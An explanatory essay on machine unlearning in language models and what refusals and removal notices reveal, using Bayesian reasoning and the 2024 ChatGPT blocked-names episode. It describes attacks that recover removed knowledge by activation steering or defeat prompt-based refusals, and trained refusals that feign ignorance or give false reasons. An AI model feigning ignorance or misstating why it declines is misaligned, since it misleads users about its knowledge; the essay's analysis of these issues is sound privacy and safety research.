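# What a Language Model Reveals When It Says That Content Was Removed

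## How content is removed from a language model and what the model can say afterwards

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or produces specified content. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that content might be a private person's home address or the full text of a novel. The model learns by predicting the next word over an enormous amount of text, and some of that text ends up stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Unlike a database, the weights have no separate row about a given person that can be found and deleted. Developers instead change the training data, adjust the weights and test the result, or leave the model unchanged and block certain answers before they reach the user.

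Users still ask about a subject after content on it has been removed, and the system has to give some reply. A removal notice is a reply, from the model or the interface around it, stating that somebody removed or blocked content on that subject. It shows the user the real reason the answer is missing. The user may also learn that the content existed, that the model had learned it, and that somebody wanted it gone. How much the user learns depends partly on how the content was removed and partly on which other replies the model might have given.

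### Ways of removing content

The earliest way for developers to remove content is to filter it out of the data before training. If the filter works, the model is never trained on the document. Filters miss a good deal, though, because texts are copied and quoted elsewhere. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) reports passages matching the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. Lines from the song also appeared in a Python file, a Stack Overflow answer and a newspaper's review of a sandwich. Earlier work cited there found that a model can complete a text word for word even after developers have removed the exact matches from its training data.

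The cleanest way to remove content from a trained model is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 180 papers, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) treat the retrained model as ideal but generally out of reach because the training data is so large. A training scheme called SISA reduces the retraining needed. The developer divides the data into parts and saves copies of the model during training, then handles a deletion by retraining from a copy that was not trained on the deleted item. SISA has to be set up before training, so it can't help with a model already trained without it.

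Most of the research therefore goes into approximate unlearning, which starts from the finished model and adjusts its weights. The developer assembles a forget set, which contains the examples or facts to remove, and usually a second set of material to keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of each next word in an example instead of raising it. The lost probability shifts to other words. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gibberish and invented facts that such models often produce to the fact that the procedure makes the right answer less likely without constraining what replaces it.

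In preference optimisation, the developer pairs each question in the forget set with the true answer and a refusal, then trains the model to favour the refusal. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models facts about 200 invented authors, then used this method to try to remove the facts about two of them. The removal looked nearly complete on the ordinary test, where one model's score for correct answers to English questions fell from 93 to about 3. The team then compared the model's internal activations before and after unlearning, took the difference as a direction, and steered the unlearned model along it. This brought back about 50% of the removed knowledge in one model and 90% in another, so the removal was only approximate.

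An output filter is a separate check that blocks or replaces the model's answer. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps all the knowledge. Related methods put the instruction to refuse in the prompt, where it is easier to defeat. Yang and colleagues tested one that shows the model several sample refusals before the real question. It recognised questions about the removed authors with 77% accuracy, which fell to 32% when an attacker added a few ordinary questions with correct answers. A filter that rejected any question naming a removed author stayed 94.5% accurate under attack.

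### Who asks for removal

Qiu and colleagues give privacy, copyright and safety as the motives for removing content. People want their personal details out of a model, and rights holders want it to stop reproducing their work. Either can make an erasure request, which is a demand to remove content about them or owned by them. In safety cases there may be no outside requester, because the developer decides that the model should not help anyone build a weapon. Requests seldom arrive in the form that an unlearning procedure needs. Jha and colleagues point out that a requester names a song or a book, and someone at the company must then work out which passages of the training data support it. For individuals, OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a form titled "Remove my personal data from ChatGPT responses". A filter on responses could do what the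 title describes without changing the weights.

In Europe, a person's removal request usually rests on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016). It lets a person have a controller, the organisation that decides how and why personal data is processed, erase data about them without undue delay. The grounds include withdrawn consent and data that the controller no longer needs, according to Agencia Tributaria's *Right of deletion*, a page from the Spanish tax agency. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions that include freedom of expression, legal claims and archiving in the public interest. Under CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection regulator, the right covers a language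 model itself if personal data can be recovered from it. CNIL considers retraining the most effective answer. It accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate, or as a stopgap until the next training run, because the controller has one month to respond and at most two more. A public figure who asks to be removed from a general-purpose model may in principle be refused, while a man whose insurance settlement appears in the output of an insurer's model should in principle get a remedy.

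### Five replies to one question

In an invented example, Ruth Pellow resigned from a school board in 2019, a local newspaper explained why, and a model learned the story in training. Pellow later got the provider to remove the story. A user now asks the model why she resigned. The model, or the interface around it, could return any of the following responses.

| Reply | Wording | What it asserts | What it merely suggests |
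|---|---|---|---|
| Removal notice | "The provider has removed information about Ruth Pellow from this model." | The model held content about her, and the provider took it out | She asked for this, and the content was unwelcome to her |
| Generic refusal | "I can't help with that question." | No answer will follow | An answer exists and some rule stands in the way |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know why Ruth Pellow resigned." | The model lacks the fact | It never had the fact |
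| Made-up answer | "She resigned to look after her mother." | A specific thing about her, which is false | Nothing is missing |
| Error message | "Something went wrong. Please try again." | A technical fault occurred | The fault is temporary and has nothing to do with Pellow |

A generic refusal doesn't show whether the cause is ignorance, policy or removal. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) calls such replies "answer avoidance", a category that includes refusals that make no explicit claim about knowledge or ability. The paper separates them from ordinary negative answers such as "there is no information about her pseudonyms", which make a claim about the subject. The two are worded so similarly that the paper's automatic search for refusal phrases confuses them and needs extra rules to tell them apart. In Pellow's case, "I can't help with that" is true,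 but "There is no record of why she resigned" is false, because the newspaper printed the reason.

A model that answers "I don't know" asserts that it lacks a fact and suggests that it never had it. Whether these claims are true depends on how the content was removed. Both are true if a filter kept every trace of the content out of the training data. After successful unlearning, only the assertion is true, because the model once had the fact. Both are false if an output filter blocks the content, because the model still has the fact. A reply that presents removed or blocked content as something the model never knew is feigned ignorance. The same reply can therefore be honest on one system and feigned ignorance on another, and the user can't tell which from the wording.

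A made-up answer is probably the worst outcome for Pellow, who asked for silence about a true story and now has a false one in circulation. It is also a common by-product of unlearning. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports both invented answers and spurious "I don't know" replies from current unlearned models. *ReLearn* (2025) trains the model to stay on topic and leave out the specifics, so that it neither refuses nor invents an answer. Asked about Pellow, such a model might remark that school board members step down for many reasons. That is true, and an inattentive user could mistake it for an answer.

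### The replies that researchers already train

Anyone who uses preference optimisation to remove content from a model has to write down what the model should say instead, and so must choose among these replies. Recent papers include their lists of replies.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used a different list of replies for each benchmark. The replies for invented authors express ignorance ("I'm unfamiliar with that topic"), while those for the Harry Potter books cite copyright ("my ability to generate content is limited by copyright laws"). The third list is for a forget set of harmful outputs. Three of the four replies printed from it also cite copyright, although copyright is irrelevant there. It seems safe to conclude that nobody chose these sentences as an accurate account of why the model would not answer.

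Xiang and colleagues drew on a pool of 100 "I don't know" templates because, they say, the model would overfit to a single fixed refusal. Most of the templates they print are harmless, such as "I'm not sure." One, "That hasn't been included in my training data", explicitly asserts what "I don't know" suggests. This was false in their experiment, since they had just trained the model on those facts. *CURaTE* (2026) uses 229 refusal expressions written by a language model.

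Yang and colleagues found the older templates mechanical and wanted refusals that were coherent, relevant to the question and informative. They had GPT-5.2 write new ones that repeat the user's question. Many cite "copyright/privacy" restrictions without specifying which applies, while others only decline. Their system scores how far the model is from having a confident answer, and when the score passes a threshold, it replaces the output with a randomly chosen template. A user who repeats the question will therefore eventually get a template that names a reason. These tests also use the same benchmark of invented authors, who have no privacy to protect.

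Models that handle images as well as text give the same mixture of refusals. In *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026), the reason given for refusing to share private information is that doing so would violate privacy rights, while some refusals to classify images give inability as the reason: "I cannot recognize the subject well enough to classify it."

The papers that explain their refusal wording cite training stability and how well the refusal reads. But a user who is refused on grounds of copyright or privacy also learns that something blocks content on that subject, so the refusal works as a removal notice whether or not its author intended one. The training pairs refusals with the forget set and ordinary answers with the material to keep, so the refusal attaches to the removed subjects in particular. If a model instead cited privacy to everyone who asked for anyone's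 address, the reason would single out nobody.

### Leaking the content and leaking the fact of removal

After a removal, a user may still find a way past the refusal and read the content, such as why Pellow resigned. A user may also learn that the model once contained something about Pellow and that somebody had it removed, perhaps without learning anything more. The dispute over removal notices is about revealing the fact of removal.

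A model can reveal that content was removed without revealing the content itself, and the reverse can also happen. An output filter that nobody can bypass protects the content, but it reveals the removal if it tells users that content was removed. A model that answers "I don't know" may hide the removal from a casual user while the content remains in its weights, as it did in the models that Xiang and colleagues steered. Research on unlearning mostly tests for leaks of content. Qiu and colleagues group the field's measurements under memorised knowledge, general usefulness, robustness and efficiency. A model could do well on all four even if its refusals identified everyone who had requested removal.

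CNIL warns that filtering outputs with a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights changes the statistical pattern of the model's replies. That change can help a membership inference attack, which tests whether particular data were in the training set, and so expose the people who objected. CNIL's first recommendation is a general rule that detects and masks everyone's personal data in outputs, with the blacklist as a fallback.

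What an outsider can learn also depends on their access to the model. Users with black-box access can only send queries and read the replies, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word). Users with white-box access have the model's weights, as anyone who downloads an open model does. The wording of a refusal matters most to black-box users, who have little else to go on, although unlearning can leave traces in outputs and weights that the wording cannot hide. White-box users do not have to run the provider's output filter, so they may never see its notice. The steering that recovered information about the invented authors required white-box access to the model both before and after unlearning.

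## Why a removal notice is evidence that something was removed

If a model replies that its provider has removed information about Ruth Pellow, most users will take the reply as evidence of a removal. A generic refusal can have the same effect if users notice that it only comes up for people who made erasure requests. One argument covers both cases:

1. The notice appears more often for subjects with a removal than for subjects without one.
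2. The user can see the notice.
3. The user knows, or can guess, that the notice follows this pattern.
4. So when the notice appears, the user has reason to think a removal more probable than before.

A removal notice is evidence to the user that something was removed if the model gives such notices more often when something was removed than when nothing was, and the user knows this. The user doesn't have to assume that the notice is true.

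### Testing the premises

Researchers have measured some of the rates behind premise 1. For subjects with a removal, the rate can be close to 100%. *REDaCT* (2026), which presents an unlearning method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, reports a coherent refusal to every question in its forget sets. The forgetting also held when another model wrote indirect questions to draw out the same facts. With other methods, according to *Unlearners Can Lie*, some unlearned models give inconsistent answers or repeat rare tokens, so a removal doesn't always produce anything that reads like a notice.

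The rate for everything else matters more, as the arithmetic below shows. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) compares replies to the same questions before and after unlearning. The original model refused none of the questions in the forget set. After unlearning, the model refused so readily that the researchers had to add "You must answer Yes or No" to get an answer.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to answer "No idea" to forgotten questions, then checked for stray refusals on closely related subjects. The model was asked 400 neighbouring questions in ten wordings each. "No idea" never appeared in the 4,000 answers, though 3.4% were refusals of some kind. The trained phrase is therefore much stronger evidence of a removal than a refusal in general. The refusal rate ranged from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing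 disputes between Britain and Iceland. All 400 questions came from material the model was trained to keep, so stray refusals could be more common on neighbouring questions outside it.

Premise 1 fails if a model uses the same words about every subject of the same kind. The premise is doubtful for a phrase like "I'm not sure", which a model might well use about any obscure school board member.

Premise 2 depends on the product as well as the model. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that users found in 2024 that certain names made ChatGPT break off the conversation but caused no trouble in the interface for software developers. A developer who used only that interface would have seen no notice from which to infer that something was removed.

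Premise 3 is easy to satisfy when the notice mentions removal, because the user can recognize the pattern from the wording. If the reply is vaguer, the user has to compare it with others. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember earlier conversations, makes this comparison by asking the same question after two versions of a conversation, only one of which contains a request to forget a fact. An assistant passes if it gives the fact in the version without the request and reports the information as unavailable in the other. Without both versions, a tester couldn't tell an assistant that forgot the fact from one that never stored it.

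An ordinary user sees only one half of such a pair, so they have to ask about other subjects instead. Suppose a user tries 1,000 names that presumably have no removal, and none of them draws the reply. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true rate among such names is then below 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 queries, which is a lot for one person but manageable for a group using a script.

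### How much the notice proves

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 9,999. Let R be the hypothesis that the provider removed content on the subject, and N the appearance of the notice. Then:

odds of R after N = odds of R before N × (probability of N if R is true ÷ probability of N if R is false)

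The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that, in a medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if the ratio is above 1, and premise 1 amounts to the claim that it is.

If one name in 10,000 has a removal and the notice always appears for those names, then a million names include 100 that have a removal and get the notice. How strongly the notice indicates a removal depends on how many other names also get it. These other names are called the cover group because they hide the names that have a removal.

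| How often other names draw the notice | Likelihood ratio | Names with a removal | Cover group | Probability of removal, given the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 | about 10 | about 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| Every name | 1 | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |

Removals are so rare that even a small error rate produces more false notices than true ones. If a model gives a false notice for only 1 name in 1,000, ten out of eleven people whose names draw a notice have had nothing removed. Medical testing has the same problem. MIT's *Bayesian Updating* (2014) uses the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder that it assumes affects 1 person in 15,000. One eye sign is ten times as common in people with the syndrome as in people without it, but someone who has the sign still has less than a 0.1% chance of having the syndrome.

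For Pellow, 9% may still be too high. It is about 900 times the starting figure, and a reporter choosing whom to look into doesn't need proof. Only the last row of the table fully protects her, because there the notice doesn't change the user's estimate at all. Adding notices at random to some other names would lower the ratio, but not to 1.

The measurements in *Unlearning That Lasts* give a rough idea of how strong this evidence might be in a real system. If the model always refuses on removed subjects and refuses on 3.4% of others, the likelihood ratio is about 29, and a refusal raises the probability of removal from 0.01% to about 0.3%. The exact phrase "No idea" is stronger evidence, but how much stronger is hard to know. It never appeared in 4,000 answers, so the rule of thumb puts its rate below 3 in 4,000, which would make the probability of removal at least 12%. But those answers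 came from 400 questions, each asked in ten wordings, and ten wordings of one question are hardly ten separate trials. If we count only the 400 questions, the rule puts the rate below 3 in 400, and the minimum drops to about 1.3%.

### From the notice to the person who asked

The user in the example is interested in Pellow and her resignation, and may draw several conclusions from the notice at once: a story about her exists, the model trained on it, the provider removed it, someone requested the removal, and that person was Pellow. To get the probability that all of these are true, the user multiplies the probabilities of each conclusion given that the earlier ones are true. The percentages below are invented, and the first three were chosen so that their product matches the 91% in the worked example.

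| Conclusion | Probability, if those above it hold | Probability that all hold so far | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story exists | 98% | 98% | The model made the story up |
| The training data contained it | 96% | 94% | The provider blocked the topic as a precaution |
| The provider removed or blocked it | 97% | 91% | The model made the notice up |
| Someone made an erasure request | 60% | 55% | The cause was a legal settlement, a safety policy or a faulty tool |
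| That person was Ruth Pellow | 70% | 38% | A relative, an employer or a stranger asked |

The story may not even exist, because people also complain about things a model has invented. Ars Technica traces ChatGPT's name filter to an Australian mayor whom the model had falsely described as imprisoned for bribery, so a user who took the block as a sign of a hidden conviction would have been wrong.

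The removed content also may not have been in the training data. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model trained on the benchmark of invented authors with the forget set left out. The model still answered a considerable portion of the forget-set questions correctly, apparently because the remaining authors were similar enough to guess from. So a provider might block a fact about Pellow that a model produced, even though no document in the training data contained it.

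The largest drop comes at the erasure request, because a removal can have other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a rule for weighing one explanation against several rivals. Each rival is compared with the favoured explanation by two ratios, one for how plausible they were beforehand and one for how well they predict the evidence. Multiplying the two ratios for each rival and adding up the products gives the odds against the favoured explanation.

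Suppose that out of 100 removals, 42 follow a request by the person named, 18 a request by somebody else, 20 a legal settlement or threat, 15 a safety policy and 5 a tool error. A notice that mentions only removal is equally probable in all of these cases, so the probability that Pellow requested the removal is 42%. A notice that mentions an erasure request would raise that to 70% if the provider uses this wording only when somebody made a request. If the provider attaches the same sentence to every removal, the probability stays at 42%. That is a real possibility, since Feng and colleagues' refusals cited copyright for harmful outputs unrelated to it.

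OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* points out that nobody could tell which David Mayer the block concerned. The inference is weaker for anyone with a common name. If there are three Ruth Pellows and a request from any of them would trigger the notice, a user with no reason to favour one has to divide the 38% by three. That leaves about 13% for the woman from the school board and puts equal suspicion on the other two, who may have had nothing to do with the notice.

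A reader can correctly infer from a removal notice that someone made a request, but still be wrong about who made it. In July 2014 Google notified the BBC that certain searches in Europe would no longer show a 2007 blog post about the investment bank Merrill Lynch. The post named only one person, the bank's former boss Stan O'Neal. In *Why has Google cast me into oblivion?*, Robert Peston, the experienced journalist who wrote the post, took the notice as a sign that O'Neal had asked to be forgotten. But searches for O'Neal's name still found it, and by the next day Peston thought it almost certain that the request came from someone who had commented on the post. In ITPro's *Google responds to BBC “right to be forgotten” blunder*, Google's Peter Barron calls Peston's first assumption "completely understandable".

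### Three objections

A user can learn something from a removal notice even if they already knew that the removed content existed. Someone who read the newspaper story about Pellow's resignation may still learn from the notice that the model contained the story and that somebody wanted it gone. They learn nothing new only if they also knew about the removal, for example because Pellow had announced it.

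A notice about Pellow can reveal more to people who already know about her. The 1 in 10,000 in the worked example is an average over all names. Among people with an embarrassing story in the local paper, the rate might be 1 in 100. A notice that is wrong for 1 name in 1,000 would then raise the probability of removal to 91% instead of 9%.

A removal notice can be evidence of a removal even if the model is neither honest nor able to explain its own behavior. There is good reason to distrust a model's account of itself. After OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer's name, The Independent quoted ChatGPT's explanation that the change "likely reflects ongoing efforts to refine the balance between accessibility and ethical considerations", while OpenAI said the name had been flagged by mistake. But if an output filter inserts a fixed sentence whenever a name is on a list, that sentence is evidence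 about the list whatever the model would say about it.

The distrust is justified when the model composes the notice itself. A model trained on refusals that mention removal might start producing them about people who never requested removal, which increases the cover group and lowers the likelihood ratio. If it did so for every name, the objection would succeed. Otherwise, distrust is a reason to use a smaller ratio, which can still leave a lot of suspicion, as the 9% row of the table shows.

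The last objection is that the removed content stays hidden. If the removal worked, the user can't learn from a notice why Pellow resigned. Hiding the content is probably enough for a novel that everyone knows is under copyright, because the removal embarrasses nobody. It isn't enough for Pellow, because the notice suggests that the reason was something she would rather people didn't read. The content can also leak if the user can guess at it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) found that some models refuse only when a text matches what they are protecting. A refusal from such a model confirms the guess.

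### When no notice appears

If a notice makes removal more probable, the absence of a notice must make it less probable. This follows from an identity in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayes' theorem. The user's starting probability is the average of the probability after a notice and the probability after no notice, weighted by how often each case occurs, so if one is above the starting probability, the other must be below it.

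The absence of a notice lowers the probability that something was removed, by an amount that depends on how reliably notices appear. Suppose a user has heard a rumour about an erasure request and thinks it 50% likely to be true. If 90% of removals produce a notice, and almost nothing else does, a reply without one lowers the probability to about 9%. If only 10% of removals produce a notice, the probability falls only to 47%. For a random name, the probability starts at 0.01%, so the change is tiny in either case. The absence of a notice therefore matters most for people already under suspicion, and a provider with reliable notices unintentionally reveals that they probably had nothing removed.

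A missing notice is evidence of a removal only if notices are more common where nothing was removed, and no provider has an obvious reason to arrange that. A suspicious user who takes a missing notice as a sign of a better-concealed removal makes the same mistake as Earl Warren, who thought during the war that the absence of sabotage confirmed the existence of a secret network of saboteurs. An essay on Read the Sequences, a site about reasoning, explains that saboteurs might well lie low, but an absence of sabotage is still more probable if there are no saboteurs.

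Inference from silence also needs a source that would have reported the fact. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* calls this epistemic coverage, a term from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. A provider's notices have poor coverage if they appear only in the chat window or accompany only some kinds of removal. Ars Technica found that ChatGPT would still discuss Mark Walters even though he had sued OpenAI for defamation, so the lack of a block didn't show that nobody had complained. Timing also matters. When Peston first noticed that his post was still in the search results, he thought Google might not have carried out the removal yet. Until that was settled, finding the post under O'Neal's name was only weak evidence that O'Neal hadn't requested the removal.

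## What a notice reveals about a person, a document or a hazardous fact

In late 2024, ChatGPT users found six names that the chatbot could not write. Within days, working from little more than an error message, they had compiled a list, proposed several theories and identified a few suspects. OpenAI and some of the people on the list have since explained parts of the episode, so the inferences that someone might draw about Ruth Pellow can be checked against what happened to real people.

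### Six names that stopped ChatGPT

The first known block began with Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that members of the public told Hood that ChatGPT had named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal. Hood was actually the whistleblower. He told The Courier, a regional newspaper, that the chatbot mixed correct names, dates and places with the false claim that he had been to jail. He sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the formal first step in an Australian defamation claim.

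Accounts of how the dispute ended differ. Ars Technica dates the resolution to April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within the 28 days Hood had allowed. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reported the following February that the company had quietly settled and agreed to remove the incorrect content. In both accounts, OpenAI agreed to remove false statements about Hood, but ChatGPT stopped writing his name altogether. A reader had pointed this out about a month after Hood threatened to sue, according to *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, an article on the technology policy blog Techdirt.

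Hardly anyone noticed for another year and a half. Then, on 26 November 2024, a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT could not handle the name David Mayer. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that when people asked who he was, ChatGPT began to answer, deleted its text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media reported that asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left produced the same error.

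Users tried other names and pooled their results on Reddit and social media. By 2 December, six days after the first Reddit post, SiliconANGLE's *Who is David Mayer?* (2024) could print all six:

- David Mayer, a name that many people share
- Brian Hood
- Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University
- Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet
- David Faber, a CNBC news anchor
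- Guido Scorza, an Italian lawyer who works for a regulator

### How an error message became a removal notice

The error message literally reported only a technical fault, with no mention of a person, request or removal. It still worked as a removal notice because users could compare what happened with different names. *ChatGPT's Voldemort*, from the German technology news site heise online, reports that ChatGPT wrote "David" and "Mayer" separately without trouble but failed on the full name for everyone who tried it. Ordinary faults don't depend on a surname, so in the previous section's terms, the cover group was almost empty.

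heise online thought that the model might have picked up a faulty association in training, in which case nobody had decided to block anything. Zittrain's experiments make this unlikely. In an essay reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025), he reports that ChatGPT ran normally if he included his middle initial or told it to write a word such as "banana" in place of his name. The error also arrived at inconsistent moments, sometimes before his name and sometimes a few syllables into it. All this suggested an output filter that checked for an exact string of letters while the model itself still knew who he was. OpenAI told Zittrain that the abrupt stop came from a patch made in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT became popular, and left largely unmodified since.

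### What users guessed and what proved right

Most of the guesses concerned who had asked for the block. The table compares them with what has come out since.

| Name | Main guesses | What is known | Did this person ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | His defamation complaint | The complaint is on record, and OpenAI agreed to remove false statements | Yes, for the false statements to go |
| Guido Scorza | A right-to-be-forgotten request | He publicised such requests, but OpenAI has not confirmed that they caused the block | Yes |
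| Jonathan Turley | His public complaint about a false accusation | He never sued, and OpenAI never contacted him | No known request |
| Jonathan Zittrain | A privacy request, or his criticism of AI | OpenAI checked his name and found fabrications | No |
| David Mayer | A request by a banking heir or a theatre historian | OpenAI says that a tool flagged the name by mistake | No, on OpenAI's account |
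| David Faber | Another privacy request | Nothing | Unknown |

Scorza is the clearest case of a correct guess. According to The Wall Street Journal, he regularly tests data protection rules on himself, and he had written on X about using European law to have his data deleted from ChatGPT. Users could learn little about him from the error that he had not already announced. The link between his request and the block is still an inference, since OpenAI would discuss only Zittrain's own case with him.

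Zittrain had never objected to anything that ChatGPT wrote about him. OpenAI had apparently spot-checked the names of a few professors around 2023 and added his to the list because of something the checker saw. A user who took the error as a sign that he had requested erasure would have been wrong, though the guess would have seemed equally safe because he has lectured on the right to be forgotten.

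OpenAI's public statements encouraged that mistake. The company first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people "to protect their privacy", which made a privacy request seem more likely for everyone on the list. It later blamed the Mayer block on a tool error, and The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* adds that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection. By then OpenAI had lifted that block but not the other five. The company told Zittrain that it also blocked names to avoid persistent hallucinations (false statements that the model keeps producing).

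A user who concluded from the error alone that the person named had asked OpenAI to remove something would have been right about Hood and Scorza, and perhaps Faber. Two or three names out of six is in line with the invented 42% in the previous section, but six names that volunteers found by chance are far too few to estimate a rate from.

Journalists disagreed about how much anyone knew about why the names stopped ChatGPT. Ars Technica claimed in a headline to know the reason, and Techdirt replied that Ars Technica was speculating like everyone else. The Ars Technica reporter answered in the comments that the filter began with Hood's complaint and existed to stop false statements about people. Zittrain's essay, published two weeks later, supports him on when the filter began and on one of its purposes. But Ars Technica had also thought that complaints probably explained every name, and Zittrain,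 whose own name was filtered, had not complained, which supports Techdirt on the individual names.

### Bystanders and unwanted publicity

Nobody has identified a David Mayer whom the block was meant to protect, but the public guessed, most often naming David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. 404 Media counted five threads about the name on one conspiracy forum, many of them naming him, and pointed out that his family is the subject of many antisemitic conspiracy theories. ChatGPT readily discussed "David de Rothschild", which was a good reason to doubt that the block was about him. He still had to tell The Guardian that he had not requested it.

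Another candidate was a theatre professor in Manchester who had died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias, and the mix-up had disrupted the professor's travel, banking and post for years. His daughter told The New York Times that he might almost have enjoyed the new attention, because it vindicated his efforts to clear up the confusion. Other families might not want a dead relative back in the news, suspected of having made an erasure request.

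Reuben Binns, a professor of human-centred computing at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way to distinguish people who share a name. A filter that matches letters can't do this. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. The teacher would get an error, and might well wonder about the pupil.

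Reporters who explained the blocks on Turley and Hood had to explain the false accusations behind them, so they repeated the stories of sexual harassment and bribery, this time with denials. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* mentions that some users had warned of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that the company had erased the people instead of the errors, and asked whether there should be a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten.

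His block was still in place in April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked about him and got "I'm unable to produce a response". People can also go on suspecting a block after it has been lifted. On 16 December 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI had fixed the problem, Turley wrote in a column that ChatGPT still would not write Mayer's name.

### OpenAI's removal process in 2026

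Blocking a whole name is a crude way to stop false information about a person. The Decoder reports that the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure who wanted ChatGPT's false information about them corrected or deleted. OpenAI refused, arguing that it could not fix the error without filtering out everything about the person.

By June 2026 OpenAI had a more detailed procedure. Anyone can use it, with or without a ChatGPT account, and a legal representative can apply for someone else. The applicant uses the company's privacy portal to list the personal details to remove, with links to chats in which they appear, detailed reasons and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. A public role counts against removal if the information relates to it. Clear errors, old events, sensitive subjects such as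 health, and information about someone's childhood count in favour of it. If the company refuses, the applicant can complain to a data protection authority.

According to the page, removed data will stop appearing in ChatGPT's responses but will remain on websites and in search engines. The page doesn't specify what a user will see instead, which might be an error, a refusal, an "I don't know" or an answer that skips one fact. Pellow would therefore have to apply without knowing whether users who asked about her could tell that something had been removed. Anyone could also find the newspaper story, which would still be online, and compare it with ChatGPT's reply.

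If a notice did appear under this procedure, it would reveal that OpenAI had examined the request and found the case for privacy stronger. The error messages of 2024 did not reveal that. The notice wouldn't show whether the information was false, out of date or merely too sensitive, and this ambiguity helps Pellow, whose story was true.

The form asks applicants whether they want a name, an email address, a phone number or a web address removed, so removals narrower than a block on a whole name may now be possible. These would be better for people like Turley, who want ChatGPT to discuss their work without inventing crimes. They would be riskier for Pellow, because if ChatGPT answered every question about her except why she resigned, users would know exactly what to look into. Blocking her whole name would hide which fact was sensitive, but the block would be much easier to notice.

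### What a copyright notice reveals about a document

An early theory also linked the blocked names to copyright. The New York Times cites work by both Zittrain and Turley in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. 404 Media tested the theory by entering the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit, and none produced an error.

A notice about a published book reveals something different from a notice about a person. People already know that the book exists and that its publisher doesn't want it copied, but they may not know whether the developer trained on it. Suppose a model replies, "We removed this book at the request of the rights holder." If the developer uses that sentence only for books in its training data, the reply confirms that the developer had a copy and trained on it.

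How much a notice adds depends on how likely the book already seemed to be in the training data. If an invented notice is 100 times as likely for a book in the data as for one outside it, a reader who was already 90% sure that a bestseller was in the data becomes 99.9% sure. For an obscure report that had only a 5% chance of being there, the same notice raises the probability to 84%. Writers of little-known, paywalled or unpublished work therefore learn the most.

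They have few other ways to find out. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the European Commission's 2025 template covers the main datasets and the largest web domains, not individual works. A notice about one title is more specific. If such notices were common, a group could use a script to ask a model about each title in a library catalogue and assemble a partial inventory of the training data, much as Reddit users assembled the list of names.

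Litigants have already used a change in ChatGPT's replies as evidence. In *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in New York in September 2023, novelists including John Grisham and George R. R. Martin alleged that ChatGPT used to quote copyrighted books fairly accurately but had since begun to reply that it could not provide verbatim excerpts from copyrighted texts. They argued that the model must have taken in whole books and could still quote them in principle, although its programmers had restrained it. That argument depends mainly on the earlier quotations, because a refusal to quote any copyrighted text would look the same for a book that the model never trained on. A notice tied to one title would be evidence even without the quotations.

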